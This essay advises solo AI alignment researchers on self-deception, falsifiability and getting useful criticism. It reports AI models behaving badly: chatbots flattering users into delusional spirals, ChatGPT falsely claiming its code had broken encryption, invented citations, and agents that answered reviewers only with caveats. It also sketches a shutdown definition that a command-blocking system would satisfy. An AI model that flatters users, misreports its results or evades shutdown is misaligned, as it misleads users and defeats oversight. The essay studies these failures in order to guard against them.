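A prize therefore meant that a proposal had survived the listed counterexamples, not that it worked. The organisers also warned that many interesting ideas hadn't won and that some of their judgement calls were fuzzy. They both came up with the counterexamples and judged the entries, so an entrant who found a counterexample far-fetched had no one independent to appeal to. But a solo researcher who entered could find out within weeks that others had already had her idea, and why it failed.

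### Is an experiment necessary?

Wentworth and Quintin Pope disagreed about how much people can learn without what Wentworth called an "Official Experiment". Wentworth had in mind evidence from close analogues of an idea. This evidence can be hard to explain to someone else, and he thought people mistake that difficulty for uncertainty. Pope thought reasoning correctly was very difficult even with many experiments, and nearly impossible without any.

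Pope's example of rewarding an AI system for making someone smile has human parallels. If a company pays its staff for high customer ratings, they may beg customers for five stars. It is reasonable to expect an AI system to find some equally unwelcome way to produce smiles. But someone who shares Pope's doubts could reply that the staff already wanted money before the company offered a bonus. Training changes what a model tends to do in the first place, so the comparison may fail.

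Wentworth and Pope were partly answering different questions. Wentworth was mainly deciding what to work on, and a researcher with ten ideas can sensibly drop one that has a 5% chance of success. Pope was objecting to people who treat an idea as refuted when they only have reasons to doubt it. A fair compromise would be to drop unpromising ideas freely but not cite them later as known failures.

Neither of them measured how often experienced researchers are right about such things without experiments. Researchers could find out by writing down their predictions before someone else runs an experiment. Until then, evidence that is hard to put into words is a particular problem for people who work alone. A reader can only trust a solo researcher who reports nothing more than a strong feeling, unless she also writes down which analogue she has in mind and why it should apply, so that the reader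 can look for a difference that makes the analogy fail.

Lawrence Chan, an alignment researcher, advises people doing machine-learning research to "touch reality" as soon as possible. A crude experiment in the first week may show a researcher that the effect she wanted to explain doesn't exist, which is much better than finding out after a year of theory. A researcher with a purely conceptual idea can't always run an experiment, but she can usually work through a small example by hand.

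Even a small example is useful only if the researcher has a hypothesis, which is easy to confuse with an intuition. "Models become stubborn" is an intuition. It becomes a hypothesis when she adds what she would expect to see in a particular model and what observation would change her mind.

### The natural abstraction hypothesis

Wentworth's natural abstraction hypothesis began as an intuition about why different people have the same concepts. A litre of air contains more than 10²² molecules, but to predict how hard it will push on a piston, an engineer needs only its temperature and the number of molecules. An abstraction, in this sense, is a short summary that keeps only the information people need for prediction. *Abstractions are not Natural*, an essay that disputes the hypothesis, describes it as the claim that a wide variety of cognitive systems should converge on the same summaries.

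If this is true, an advanced AI system will probably have concepts such as "tree" and "person" that are close to ours, which should make it easier to tell the system what we care about. If it is false, the system might be more like the one in the Alignment Research Center's hardest cases, which predicts the world very well using concepts that have no simple translation into human ones.

In April 2021, Wentworth received $35,000 to develop tools for testing the hypothesis. Four of the Long-Term Future Fund's six managers gave his application the highest possible score, according to the fund's report on that round of grants, *May 2021* (2021). Evan Hubinger, who explained the decision, expected the work to reveal a good deal about how models use abstractions, but not to change his mind much about whether AI systems might turn out aligned by default.

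Wentworth first developed the mathematics. His "telephone theorem" is about information that passes along a chain, as in the children's game. If each player loses 10% of some detail, only about 0.5% of it is left after 50 players (0.9⁵⁰). After a long enough chain, the only information left about the original message is what the players pass on without loss. Wentworth's idea was that natural concepts consist of information that survives over long distances, as a gas's temperature does after the details of each molecule's motion are lost. Another of his results extends a theorem from the 1930s about when a short summary, such as an average, can keep everything useful in a large set of data.

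In 2023, Lawrence Chan, Leon Lang and Erik Jenner published *Natural Abstractions*, a long review of this work. The review separated the claim that many systems learn similar abstractions from Wentworth's mathematical description of those abstractions, so a researcher could reject the mathematics without rejecting the claim. Chan wrote a formal proof of the telephone theorem, and Lang wrote a formal proof of the other result.

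They also found that several key claims had no theoretical support, and they doubted that the theory was a good way to find out whether different systems converge. They were worried that there had still been no major experimental tests almost two years after Wentworth announced the testing project.

Wentworth agreed that the support was missing. He wrote that he had been overexcited about one claim and had stated it too strongly. He had also assumed for some time that the constraints in his theory would always lead to short summaries, mistaking intuitions from physics for a result. After critics went through the mathematics, he gave up this assumption and thought it might not be true in general.

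He later worked with David Lorell on "natural latents", a more precise version of the idea. Suppose somebody flips a bent coin 2,000 times. Once you know how strongly it favours heads, seeing the first 1,000 flips doesn't help you predict the rest. You can also estimate this bias from either half of the flips, usually to within about three percentage points. The bias is a natural latent because it accounts for everything the two halves have in common and you can work it out from either one.

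In 2025, Wentworth and Lorell proved that such concepts can be translated. Roughly, if two agents make the same predictions and one uses a natural latent, that latent must be a function of the hidden quantities the other uses to explain the same observations. The result holds approximately if the conditions are approximately true. A researcher can now try to check whether a particular concept in a particular model meets the conditions, though the theorem doesn't show that "tree" or "person" does.

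The best-known experimental evidence comes from other people. Minyoung Huh and colleagues reported in 2024 that as image models and language models improve, they increasingly represent the same things as similar, as one would expect if the hypothesis were true. But the measured agreement reached only about 0.16 out of 1, and the researchers left open whether that was a lot or a little. The models also learned from pictures and text made by people, so they may have picked up human concepts from that data rather than from the world itself.

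Wentworth's supporters and critics have also disagreed about what would refute the hypothesis. One sceptic noticed that people didn't treat examples of systems with different abstractions as evidence against it, and asked what strong evidence would be. Wentworth's answer is fairly specific. He expects generally capable systems that deal with mostly the same environment to converge on the same abstractions even if their goals differ, so a failure to converge would count against the hypothesis.

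This answer excludes many apparent counterexamples, such as a thermostat, which has very few abstractions of any kind. That is reasonable if researchers can judge how capable a system is without looking at its concepts. If they called a system capable only when it had the expected concepts, no system could count against the hypothesis.

### How a claim stops forbidding anything

A claim is falsifiable if it rules out something that somebody could in principle observe. An author can revise a claim until it no longer rules anything out, and not notice, because each change may look like an ordinary correction.

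Suppose a researcher claims that training a language model to admit its mistakes in arithmetic will also make it admit more of its mistakes in code. She tests this on 100 pieces of code that contain known mistakes. Before the training, the model admits 40 of them, and afterwards it admits 41. A difference this small could easily be chance. She rewrites the claim three times instead of concluding that she was wrong.

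| Version of the claim | What it forbids |
|---|---|
| Original: "Training a model to admit its mistakes in arithmetic makes it admit more of its mistakes in code." | A trained model that admits no more of its mistakes in code than before |
| With an exception: "This happens unless the model sees code as a different kind of task." | The same failure, but only in a model that sees the tasks as alike |
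| With a smaller scope: "This happens in models far more capable than today's." | A failure in models that don't exist yet |
| With a new meaning: "The training gives a model inner candour, which its answers need not show." | Nothing |

The exception might be true. She could test it by looking inside the model for signs that it handles code and arithmetic differently, then using those signs to predict where the training will work. But if her only evidence that the model "sees code as a different kind of task" is that the training failed, no result could disprove the second version either.

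The third version makes a real prediction, but nobody can check it for years, and by then she may have built a large theory on it. In the last version, her claim has shifted from what the model does to something behind its behaviour, so when a critic mentions the 41 mistakes, she can sincerely reply that he has confused candour with mere answers.

Exceptions can also give a worthless theory an excellent record. Suppose a theory makes predictions about eight kinds of task and has a 50% chance of being right about each. On average, it will be right about four. If its author then adds an exception for each failure, the theory will have been right about every case it still covers.

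A failed prediction can also lead to a better theory. The researcher might suggest that the training works only when a model can check its own answers, as it easily can in arithmetic. If so, letting both models run their code should help the trained model more than the untrained one. This theory explains the disappointing result, and it would be wrong if the trained model gained no more than the untrained one, which she can test next week.

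The philosopher Imre Lakatos used this difference to judge whole research programmes. He thought scientists are right to protect a theory's central ideas from early failures by changing the surrounding assumptions. A programme is progressive if these changes lead to new predictions and some of the predictions come true. It is degenerating if the changes only explain away past failures.

Astronomers twice tried to reconcile a planet's orbit with Newton's theory by proposing an unknown planet, and only the first attempt succeeded. When Uranus strayed from its predicted path, some of them proposed that an unknown planet was pulling on it. Urbain Le Verrier calculated where that planet should be, and in 1846 observers in Berlin found Neptune within a degree of that position. Mercury's orbit also differed slightly from the prediction, so Le Verrier proposed another planet, closer to the Sun. Astronomers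 searched for it for decades and never found it. In 1915, Einstein's general theory of relativity explained Mercury's orbit without an extra planet.

Both proposals were respectable because astronomers could test each one by looking in a particular place. Lakatos also imagined a physicist who keeps defending Newton's theory after the search fails. He says that a cloud of dust is hiding the planet. When a satellite doesn't find the cloud, he says that a magnetic field disturbed its instruments. He always has another explanation ready, so he never counts a failed search against Newton's theory.

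### Weak critics and fringe physics

Criticism can make the problem worse if most of it is poor. In *The main way I've seen people turn ideologically crazy* (2025), Andy Masley describes people who adopt an extreme idea and then meet many critics, almost all of whom turn out to be badly informed or to dislike the idea because of the group they belong to. The believers are often right about their critics, but they wrongly conclude that the idea is therefore more likely to be true.

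Masley made this mistake at 17. A conservative acquaintance objected to a treaty under which the United States and Russia would both give up nuclear weapons, and asked how America would then fight terrorists. Masley took this as more evidence against conservatism. He now thinks it was evidence only that one person knew little about nuclear weapons.

Masley writes about politics and veganism, and his evidence is his own experience, but the mistake in reasoning is the same in research. Suppose 100 people read an alignment theory and 95 of them know too little to judge it. Those 95 will make bad objections whether the theory is right or wrong, so their objections aren't evidence either way. The author needs to hear from the other five. If she has spent a year refuting the 95, she may feel that her theory has survived a lot of criticism, even though nobody has tested it yet.

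He recommends ignoring most critics and looking for the best ones, who know the basic facts and aren't just fighting for their side. An author with a private framework would have to apply this advice carefully, because if she counts her own terms among "the basic facts", no one else will qualify. A fairer test would be whether a critic knows the problem the framework is meant to solve.

The sociologists Harry Collins, Andrew Bartlett and Luis Reyes-Galindo have studied fringe physics, the work of people who reject parts of mainstream physics and mostly publish outside its journals. They distinguish the fringe from the mainstream by how people work rather than by whether their theories are true. They argue that mainstream physicists value dissent but expect to reach a consensus eventually, while fringe physicists treat dissent much more as an end in itself. Many fringe physicists aren't isolated,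 since they have their own organisations and places to publish. But they can't do much to correct one another if each defends a different theory and none expects to give theirs up.

Alignment has no consensus comparable to that of physics, so rejecting the majority view is not a bad sign in itself. Crank-like work claims a great deal, ignores earlier research and treats every criticism as a misunderstanding. Some physicists have written checklists for recognising it. The changes in the table above can make a reasonable theory fit this description, because once a theory no longer rules out any result, its author can sincerely believe that no criticism applies.

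### How long should a young theory have?

Some good theories look bad for a long time. If the Earth goes round the Sun, nearby stars should appear to shift slightly over the year. Astronomers looked for this shift and couldn't see it. Supporters of Copernicus replied that the stars must be too far away, which sounded like an excuse. They were right, but nobody measured the shift convincingly until 1838, almost 300 years after Copernicus published his theory.

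Lakatos thought critics should treat young programmes leniently for this sort of reason. He even accepted that a person could rationally stay with a degenerating programme, because it might recover. But he expected its supporters to be open about how badly it was doing, and he thought journals could reject their papers and funders could refuse them money.

Hubinger offered a funder's version of this defence when he explained Wentworth's grant. He would have supported the grant even if the project hadn't excited him, because he thinks people who have done good work should have "a sort of tenure" to pursue ideas that others doubt. He added that Scott Garrabrant and Abram Demski, who work in the same area, thought highly of Wentworth's work. This argument depends on earlier work that other people could judge, so it doesn't help someone whose only work so far is an untested theory.

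The Copernicans' excuse also had a limit, since it implied that good enough telescopes would eventually show the shift. A solo researcher can set a limit for herself by writing down, before she starts, what she expects to find, when she will look and what would make her stop. For the claim about admitting mistakes, she might write:

- By 1 June, I will have tested three models that anyone can download.
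- If fewer than two of them admit at least ten more mistakes per 100, I will drop the claim.
- I may add one exception, but only if it predicts a result that I haven't seen yet.
- A former colleague will decide whether I have kept to this.

She can't be as exact about a theory of systems that don't exist yet, but she could set a date by which she will have a definition that a stranger can apply, or a worked example that a critic has tried to find flaws in. In the fund's report on its 2021 grants, another manager, Daniel Eth, recommended that independent researchers share more of their unfinished work, because they often lack feedback on both their projects and their skills.

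Wentworth advised someone planning a shared house for new alignment researchers to watch how often people switched projects or ideas. He thought people who are learning tend to change what they work on, although the measure would stop working if anyone tried to score well on it. By that measure, a researcher who has answered every objection for three years but changed only her wording has probably learned very little from her critics.

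## Language models as the only reviewer

A solo researcher who can't find a critic can ask a language model to review her work at any hour and get an answer within seconds. Current models can find many mistakes in a draft. But they also tend toward sycophancy, agreeing with or flattering the user even when that makes their answers less accurate. A researcher who shows her ideas only to a model may therefore become more confident without learning whether she is right.

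### How a conversation can replace criticism

Suppose the researcher who coined "goal inertia", after seeing that a small model was slow to learn a second task, discusses her theory with a chatbot. The conversation might go like this:

1. She asks how goal inertia grows as models become more powerful. The question assumes that goal inertia exists, and so does the answer.
2. She suggests that goal inertia will make powerful models resist correction. The chatbot calls this an important insight and adds three examples that fit.
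3. She asks for a formal version. The chatbot proposes that retraining works with probability e^(−kD), where D is the model's "inertial depth" and k is a constant. She can now calculate that the probability falls from 37% to 14% as kD rises from 1 to 2. But nobody has measured k or D, and the equation would look just as impressive if goal inertia didn't exist.
4. A reader objects that she has only studied two small models. She pastes the objection into the chat and asks how to answer it. The chatbot writes a fluent reply, which explains that the reader has confused goal inertia with ordinary slow learning.

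At the last step she asked the chatbot for a rebuttal, so it wrote one. Its earlier answers also shaped its later ones, because a model bases each reply on the conversation so far. By the end she had a theory, an equation and an answer to her critic, but the only outside check was the reader's objection, which she had dismissed.

### Three weeks with ChatGPT

Something similar happened to Allan Brooks, a corporate recruiter near Toronto, in May 2025. *Chatbots can go into a delusional spiral. Here’s how it happens*, a New York Times report reprinted by DT Next, follows his conversation with ChatGPT, which took about 300 hours over 21 days. He began by asking for a simple explanation of pi. He then remarked that physicists seemed to take a two-dimensional approach to a four-dimensional world, and ChatGPT called this "incredibly insightful". He and ChatGPT developed a "mathematical framework"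 in which numbers could change over time.

Brooks had doubts and asked ChatGPT for a reality check more than 50 times, and each time it reassured him. When he wanted proof, it wrote programs that were supposed to break standard encryption, and when these made little progress, it falsely reported that they had worked. Terence Tao, a leading mathematician who looked at the material for the newspaper, said that it blurred the technical and informal meanings of mathematical terms, a problem Brooks didn't have the training to notice.

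He wrote to security agencies and other experts, but almost nobody answered. ChatGPT told him they were silent because his findings were so serious.

Brooks finally described the whole thing to Google's Gemini, which put the chance that it was true at close to 0%. The journalists later gave Gemini and Anthropic's Claude parts of the original conversation and had each write the next reply. Both went along with the story much as ChatGPT had. This suggests that Gemini's first answer was better mainly because Brooks had started a new conversation, although the journalists tested only one version of each model.

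Brooks wasn't a researcher, and a mathematician would probably have spotted the fake results. But Brooks also took his doubts back to the conversation that had produced the claims, and even an expert could make that mistake.

Some newer models are less likely to encourage a user's false beliefs. 404 Media's *Researchers Simulated a Delusional User to Test Chatbot Safety* covers an experiment in which Grok and Gemini encouraged a simulated user's delusions, while Claude and a newer ChatGPT model pushed back.

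### A fresh session

A LessWrong user called eggsyntax published a guide for people in this situation in September 2025, *Your LLM-assisted scientific breakthrough probably isn’t real*. It lists signs that someone may have fooled themselves with a model's help, including:

- A model has confirmed the breakthrough, either in a long conversation or with its memory of earlier chats switched on.
- The idea combines several fields, such as physics, AI and consciousness, and uses new terms or words like "recursive" and "emergent".
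- The person hasn't published peer-reviewed research in the area.
- The model praises the person as well as the idea, or treats the person's doubts as a sign that the idea is right.

Some of these also fit good alignment research, which often borrows from several fields, so the guide treats them as reasons to test an idea, not as evidence that it is wrong.

The test takes a few minutes. The researcher opens a session with a model she has never shown the idea, ideally from a new account or, failing that, with all memory and personalisation switched off. She attaches a document that sets out the idea and its evidence, then asks how valid and novel the project is and whether the mathematics is correct. She doesn't say the work is hers, because models often give people flattering answers about their own work. If the answer is critical, she shouldn't show it to the model she used to develop the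 idea, because the reply may well persuade her to dismiss the criticism.

Before she reads the model's answer, she should also decide how much weight to give it. Suppose she thinks her idea has a 5% chance of being right, and that the model would approve 80% of right ideas and 40% of wrong ones. Approval should raise her estimate only to about 10%, and rejection should lower it to about 2%. If she works this out afterwards, she may be tempted to treat approval as proof and rejection as an error.

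Those approval rates are invented, but she could roughly estimate the real ones by running the same test on a few sound recent papers about her subject and on copies in which she has broken the main argument.

The guide recommended GPT-5-Thinking and Claude Opus 4.1, both of which are now out of date, but the test works with any current model.

As a second step, eggsyntax wants people to state a specific, quantitative hypothesis, record its predictions in advance, and run an experiment that could prove it false. In a comment on the guide, Charlie Steiner objected that this standard of science is too narrow. Scientists also build equipment, collect observations without a hypothesis, and find simpler explanations for known results. He preferred to ask whether the person knows the current state of the field and has worked hard to make the idea useful to other scientists.

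eggsyntax agreed with most of this but was afraid to loosen the rule. Readers who had been fooled would assume that any exception applied to them. This is a sensible worry in a short guide for the general public. For conceptual alignment research, Steiner's questions are fairer, since much of it can't produce an experiment yet, but a researcher can't answer them reliably by asking the same chatbot.

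One reader found the guide while working on a project that matched many of its signs, and described the experience in a comment the following year. The reader felt crushed, but believed the model had only helped organise the reader's own reasoning, half decided that the guide didn't apply, and kept going. Experts didn't answer the reader's emails. The reader also refused to post the ideas publicly in case they were good, so people who might have explained their flaws never saw them. Eventually the reader decided to write a paper for peer review, because referees would have to honestly try to judge it. The reader still thought that warnings like the guide could discourage people with sensible ideas.

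### Experiments on flattery and confidence

Batista and Griffiths (2026), in *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI*, gave 557 people a version of Wason's number task in which a chatbot supplied the examples. Everyone first saw 2, 4, 6, guessed the rule, and rated their confidence from 0 to 100. They did the same after each of two more sets of numbers. The real rule was that all three numbers are even.

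Every set the researchers arranged fitted the real rule, but the way the chatbot, based on GPT-5.1, chose sets varied by group. If someone guessed "numbers going up by 2", the chatbot in one group might show 8, 10, 12, which fits the guess, while in another it might show 2, 8, 14, which doesn't. A third group saw sets from a random list. For a fourth, the researchers didn't tell the chatbot how to choose.

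| How the chatbot chose the numbers | Participants who found the rule | Average change in confidence (points) |
|---|---|---|
| At random | 29.5% | −56.8 |
| To break the participant's guess | 14.1% | −20.6 |
| To fit the participant's guess | 8.4% | +9.5 |
| By its default behaviour | 5.9% | +5.4 |

People who used the default chatbot did no better than those whose chatbot was instructed to confirm their guesses. Most people in the random group also failed to find the rule, but they became much less sure of their wrong answers.

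The task took about five minutes and paid $1.10, so it was very different from years of research. In the random group, 16% of people dropped out before giving a final rating, compared with 2% in the group that saw confirming sets, and this difference may have distorted the comparison of confidence. But OpenAI had already made reducing sycophancy a goal for GPT-5, an earlier model than the one in this experiment.

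Batista and Griffiths also proved that this kind of feedback would mislead a perfectly rational person who took it for unbiased evidence. For example, 70 out of 100 people might guess "numbers going up by 2" and the other 30 "even numbers". If a chatbot gives each person examples that fit their own guess, they become more confident, but on average the split stays at 70 to 30, so the group has learned nothing about which rule is right.

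In *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians*, Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2026) simulated longer conversations about a question with two possible answers. In each round, the user says which answer she favours, and the chatbot mentions one of the two pieces of evidence it has. Each genuine piece of evidence has a 60% chance of pointing to the right answer.

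At first, the simulated user thinks the two answers are equally likely and trusts the chatbot completely. Each piece of evidence multiplies her odds by 1.5 (0.6/0.4) in favour of the answer it supports. Once she has heard 12 more pieces for the wrong answer than for the right one, she is over 99% sure of the wrong answer. When the chatbot always flattered her and could invent evidence, she became this sure within 100 rounds in about half of the simulated conversations.

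Forcing the chatbot to tell the truth helped, but it could still mislead the user by choosing which true evidence to mention. An impartial chatbot would mention evidence for the wrong answer 40% of the time. If the user favours that answer, a flattering chatbot with two pieces of evidence will have at least one supporting it to mention 64% of the time (1 − 0.6²).

Warning users that the chatbot might flatter them also made them go wrong much less often. Even so, a chatbot that could invent evidence and flattered them in 10% to 50% of its replies misled more of them than an impartial one did. When it flattered them much more often than that, they noticed and stopped relying on it.

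These simulations show that flattery can mislead even a careful person, but they don't measure how often it does. The simulated user also has no other source of evidence. Most people have other sources, but someone whose only reviewer is a chatbot has largely given them up.

Researchers also can't choose an honest model by how helpful it feels. Batista and Griffiths describe an experiment by Rathje and colleagues in which people rated sycophantic replies as better and were more willing to use the chatbot again.

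### References that don't exist

A commenter on eggsyntax's guide found that one of the most productive questions to ask a model is what related work exists. This is a good question for a solo researcher who may be reinventing something, provided that the papers the model lists are real.

Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, checked 111 million references in 2.5 million papers from arXiv, bioRxiv, SSRN and PubMed Central. They searched for each title in scholarly databases and then, if necessary, on Google Scholar. Some titles are missing because authors misspelled them or databases have gaps, so the researchers used the rate of missing titles before chatbots became common as a baseline and attributed only the excess to language models.

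They estimated that these collections would gain 146,932 invented references in 2025. The data ended in August, so the figure assumes the trend continued for the rest of the year. By August, about one reference in 250 on arXiv was invented, and about one in 50 on SSRN, which hosts mainly social science. Most invented references were spread thinly across many papers.

Small teams and people early in their careers were especially likely to cite papers that don't exist. When an arXiv paper had invented references, its last author had published 62% fewer earlier papers than the last author on a similar paper without them. Zhao and colleagues suggest that less experienced authors find it harder to notice a fake because they know the literature less well. A small team also has fewer people who might check the references, although the audit can't show that this is the reason.

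About 79% of the invented references got past arXiv's moderators. Among bioRxiv preprints later published in journals, 85% of the invented references remained in the published version. A solo researcher therefore can't count on a journal to catch them, but she can catch them herself by opening every paper she cites. Reading the relevant passage also lets her catch real papers that don't support her claim, which this audit couldn't detect.

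### Mistakes that models can find

Models are much better at finding mistakes than their flattery might suggest. In *Auditing AI peer reviewers*, Zubeldia, Bolliet and colleagues (2026) planted 357 mistakes in 30 recent papers, half on astrophysics and half on machine learning. The mistakes included a flipped minus sign, percentages that added up to more than 100, and an abstract that contradicted the paper. Twelve AI reviewers then looked for them. Some were single models, given either a one-sentence request for a referee report or 978 lines of instructions.

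| Model and instructions | Mistakes found in astrophysics | Mistakes found in machine learning |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, one sentence | 61% | 64% |
| GPT-5.5, detailed | 61% | 81% |
| Claude Opus 4.7, one sentence | 37% | 44% |
| Claude Opus 4.7, detailed | 53% | 72% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, one sentence | 12% | 11% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, detailed | 37% | 51% |

A researcher who asks one model for a quick review may miss most of her mistakes, even though a different model or a better prompt would reveal many of them. The best systems found more than half of even the subtle mistakes.

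Requiring a model to read the cited papers can also help it catch citation mistakes. Claude Code, a version of Claude that can run programs and download papers, could have looked up the cited papers in the astrophysics test but never did. A system built by Zubeldia and colleagues had to read each one, and it found 47% of the planted citation mistakes, compared with 27% for Claude Code. It had no such advantage in machine learning, where the models seemed to have learned the literature better. A researcher in an obscure area should therefore attach the papers she cites rather than rely on the model to fetch them.

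Language models sometimes report mistakes that don't exist. When the leading systems reviewed papers without planted mistakes, 30% of their complaints about the mathematics in astrophysics papers were false, as were 67% of those in machine learning papers, compared with only 3% of their general complaints. A researcher with no one else to ask has to check each alleged error in an equation herself, or she may change something that was right.

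Planted mistakes may also be easier to find than natural ones, and the study deliberately left out judgements of whether a paper is new or important. Two other studies suggest that models have more trouble with such judgements and with faulty reasoning. *How Well Do LLMs Perform in Peer Review?* (Lu, Luo and Yu, 2026) compared GPT-4o's reviews of papers from two finance conferences with whether the top finance journals later published them. GPT-4o's judgements of correctness and clarity helped to predict publication, but its judgements of originality and significance didn't. The same division between correctness and contribution appeared with GPT-5. Publication is an imperfect sign of importance, but it doesn't depend on the model.

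*ProReviewer* (2026) describes a test on 115 papers, each with one planted error in a finding, result or conclusion. The best system mentioned only 27% of these errors in its reviews. It ran on a fairly small model, so the largest models may do better. Some of the planted errors appeared in its working notes but not in its reviews, so a researcher who uses such a system should read the notes as well.

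A language model can give high marks to weak papers. In *Do large language models scrutinise what they review?*, Alharbi (2026) had two older open-weight models review 165 conference submissions. Working from the text alone, the models gave every group of papers an average score of 7.0 to 7.2 out of 10, including the papers that human reviewers had clearly rejected with an average of 3.4. The models found only 12% of the planted errors. Adding one sentence that told them to check the paper's claims against one another raised this to 22%.

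Experience at AAAI-26, a large conference, was more encouraging. The conference added an AI review to the human reviews of all 22,977 papers in its main review process, for less than $1 a paper. *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* (Biswas, Schoepp and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey in which participants rated the AI reviews better than human ones at identifying technical errors but more likely to dwell on minor issues. Among reviewers and committee members, 47% thought the AI review had found problems a human would have had difficulty catching, and 49% thought it had missed points a human would probably have caught. The survey was voluntary and measured opinions, but its results fit the pattern in the experiments.

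### Proofs that a computer has checked

A solo researcher can check mathematical work with Lean, a proof checker that is unaffected by flattery. The researcher writes the definitions, theorem and proof in Lean's own programming language, and a language model can do much of this writing. If a step is false, Lean rejects the proof, however convincing the model's explanation is.

Checking proofs in Lean is valuable because language models may try to prove things that aren't true. *BrokenMath* (2025) tests whether models notice that a theorem is false when asked to prove it. Its 504 false theorems were made by altering mathematics competition problems so that they still look plausible. Lean would reject a proof of any of them, as long as the theorem was translated accurately into Lean's language.

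Lean can check a proof, but not whether the definitions fit the problem. Suppose a researcher wants an AI system that people can always switch off. She calls a system "obedient" if it shuts down after every shutdown command it receives, and Lean accepts her proof that her design is obedient. A system that blocks all incoming commands is also obedient by this definition, because it never receives one. If her design allows this, the system can stop people from switching it off even though the theorem is true.

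She could fix the definition by counting every command an operator sends. To see why this is needed, someone has to think of a system that blocks those commands, and a proof checker won't reveal that case.

She also needs to read what Lean has checked, especially if a model wrote it. The model may have replaced her theorem with an easier one, or added an assumption that already contains most of what she wanted to prove. If her assumptions contradict each other, Lean will accept a proof of anything. Lean also lets people mark an unfinished step with the word "sorry", and a hurried user may overlook the warning it gives. A Lean command lists the axioms a theorem depends on, which exposes some of these problems, but not a bad definition.

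### Good engineering, rejected papers

In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested whether AI agents could do a whole research project. They took the central questions of two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. For each question, they gave an agent based on Claude Opus 4.8 six days, $3,000 to spend on running the model, and further computing power for experiments. Each paper's authors then reviewed the agent's work as they would a conference submission.

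The agents did all the engineering without human help, but the authors scored both papers as clear rejections, 2 and 1 out of 6. They thought the agents had chosen data and experiments without good reasons and drawn conclusions that didn't follow from the evidence. The agents had started with ideas much like the authors' own, tested them on small datasets they had hand-picked or made up, and presented weak negative results as real findings.

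Both agents had instructions to send drafts to AI reviewers, and across dozens of revisions their own review process never recommended acceptance. The AI reviews raised many of the problems that the human authors later found, but the agents mostly responded by adding caveats. Both gave up their most ambitious aims within the first ten hours, never fundamentally changed direction after that, and finished with more than half of their model budget unspent.

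A language model can give a solo researcher good criticism, but she may answer each objection by adding an exception to her claim. Somebody still has to decide whether the criticism is serious enough to start again.

Two papers are a very small sample. The human reviewers knew an AI agent had written the work and may have preferred their own approach. Kirgis and colleagues repeated one of the projects with GPT-5.6 Sol and saw nearly all the same failures, but they haven't yet reported results for the newest models.

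A study of chemistry tasks found a similar weakness. According to Science News' *AI bots ignore evidence. Can we trust them with science?*, AI agents ignored evidence at least once in 68% of 619 tasks and used contradictory evidence to change their answers in only 26%. The study didn't include reasoning models, which work through a problem step by step before answering, so its results may not apply to the best current systems.

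### What a solo researcher can hand over

A language model can now do much of the checking a careful colleague would do on a finished draft, but it is a poor substitute for someone who knows whether the project is worth doing.

| Possible mistake | Who or what can catch it |
|---|---|
| A wrong calculation or contradictory numbers | A current model with detailed instructions, preferably one that runs code |
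| A reference that doesn't exist | A search for the paper |
| A source that doesn't support the claim | A model with the source attached, or the researcher if she reads it |
| A false step in a formal proof | Lean |
| A definition that doesn't fit the problem | A person who knows the problem, with a model to suggest awkward cases |
| An idea that is old or unimportant | A specialist, after a model has helped to search for earlier work |
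| A project that she should abandon | A person with no stake in it, or a stopping rule that she wrote in advance |

Language models can still help a solo researcher find the harder mistakes if she asks for something she can check. Asking whether her definition of obedience is good encourages the model to praise it. She can instead ask the model to describe a system that meets the definition but that nobody can switch off. It may describe one that blocks commands from reaching it, and she can check the example herself. If the model finds no such system, she should still show the definition to a person.

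## Warning signs that peers and funders look for

A solo researcher who asks a person to judge her work may get only a few minutes of their time. Grant managers and forum moderators receive more proposals than they can study closely, so they look for signs that one isn't worth the effort. Each of these signs also appears in some good work, and reviewers seldom find out whether a proposal they rejected was good.

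### Six signs and their innocent explanations

| Sign | What people take it to show | Innocent explanation | Question that separates the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| No engagement with prior art | The author hasn't looked, and may be repeating an old failure | The earlier work uses other words or belongs to another field | What did you search for, and what is the closest thing you found? |
| Undefined terms | Only the author can judge the work | The idea is young, and she has examples but no definition yet | Can you give one case that the term covers and one that it doesn't? |
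| No stated way to be wrong | The claim rules nothing out | The claim is about systems that don't exist yet | If somebody built the system tomorrow, what result would make you drop the claim? |
| No output or negative results | The project failed and the author won't say so | She was ill, or publishing the work could do harm | What did you try, and what did you learn when it didn't work? |
| The same idea after years of criticism | Criticism changes only the wording | The critics were poor, or the idea is right | What was the best objection, and what did you change because of it? |
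| Claims far beyond the evidence | The author mistakes a hope for a result | She has oversold a modest result that is sound | What is the smallest claim that your evidence supports? |

A project can show one of these signs for years and still be sound. Kosoy and Appel's first posts on infra-Bayesianism used so many new terms that some admirers couldn't follow them, and Wentworth's natural abstraction hypothesis went almost two years without a major experimental test. But all three researchers could have answered the questions in the last column. Kosoy and Appel had defined their terms, and Wentworth could say what kind of result would count against his hypothesis.

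The questions work best in conversation, because an applicant who receives them in writing can use a language model to write plausible answers. A modest answer may be more reassuring than an impressive one. If a researcher admits that she hasn't looked for earlier work, a funder can ask her to spend a few days looking, but it is harder to help someone who is sure that no earlier work exists.

### Why funders say no

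Funders seldom explain individual rejections in public, since an explanation could reveal private information or discourage other people from applying. Linch (2023), in *Select examples of adverse selection in longtermist grantmaking*, got around this by disguising the cases. Linch assessed applications for the Long-Term Future Fund as a volunteer and occasional contractor. ("Longtermist" funders give money to projects that they hope will improve the far future, for example by making advanced AI safer.)

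In one case, an academic asked for money for what they claimed was a new line of safety research, in an area that none of the fund's managers knew. Linch asked around until a respected scientist in a neighbouring field explained that such work was common there. In a later comment, Linch treated the false claim, like any serious misrepresentation to a funder, as a problem with the applicant's character rather than competence.

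Linch knew details that the disguised version leaves out, so this may have been fair. But a solo researcher can make the same false claim in good faith if the earlier work uses different terms and she has no colleague who knows them. Her application would look just like a dishonest one, so a funder should at least ask what she searched for.

Two other applicants had already received research grants from the fund. One had produced no results, not even negative ones, and hadn't explained why. The other had produced results, but the managers thought them too mediocre to justify more money. Linch believed this was perhaps the most common reason on the list.

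A page about what went wrong would have helped the applicant with no results. But sometimes the explanation is private. Linch gives the example of a family tragedy, and thinks a funder who hears about one in confidence shouldn't pass it on. The next funder then sees only that there are no results, unless the applicant explains again.

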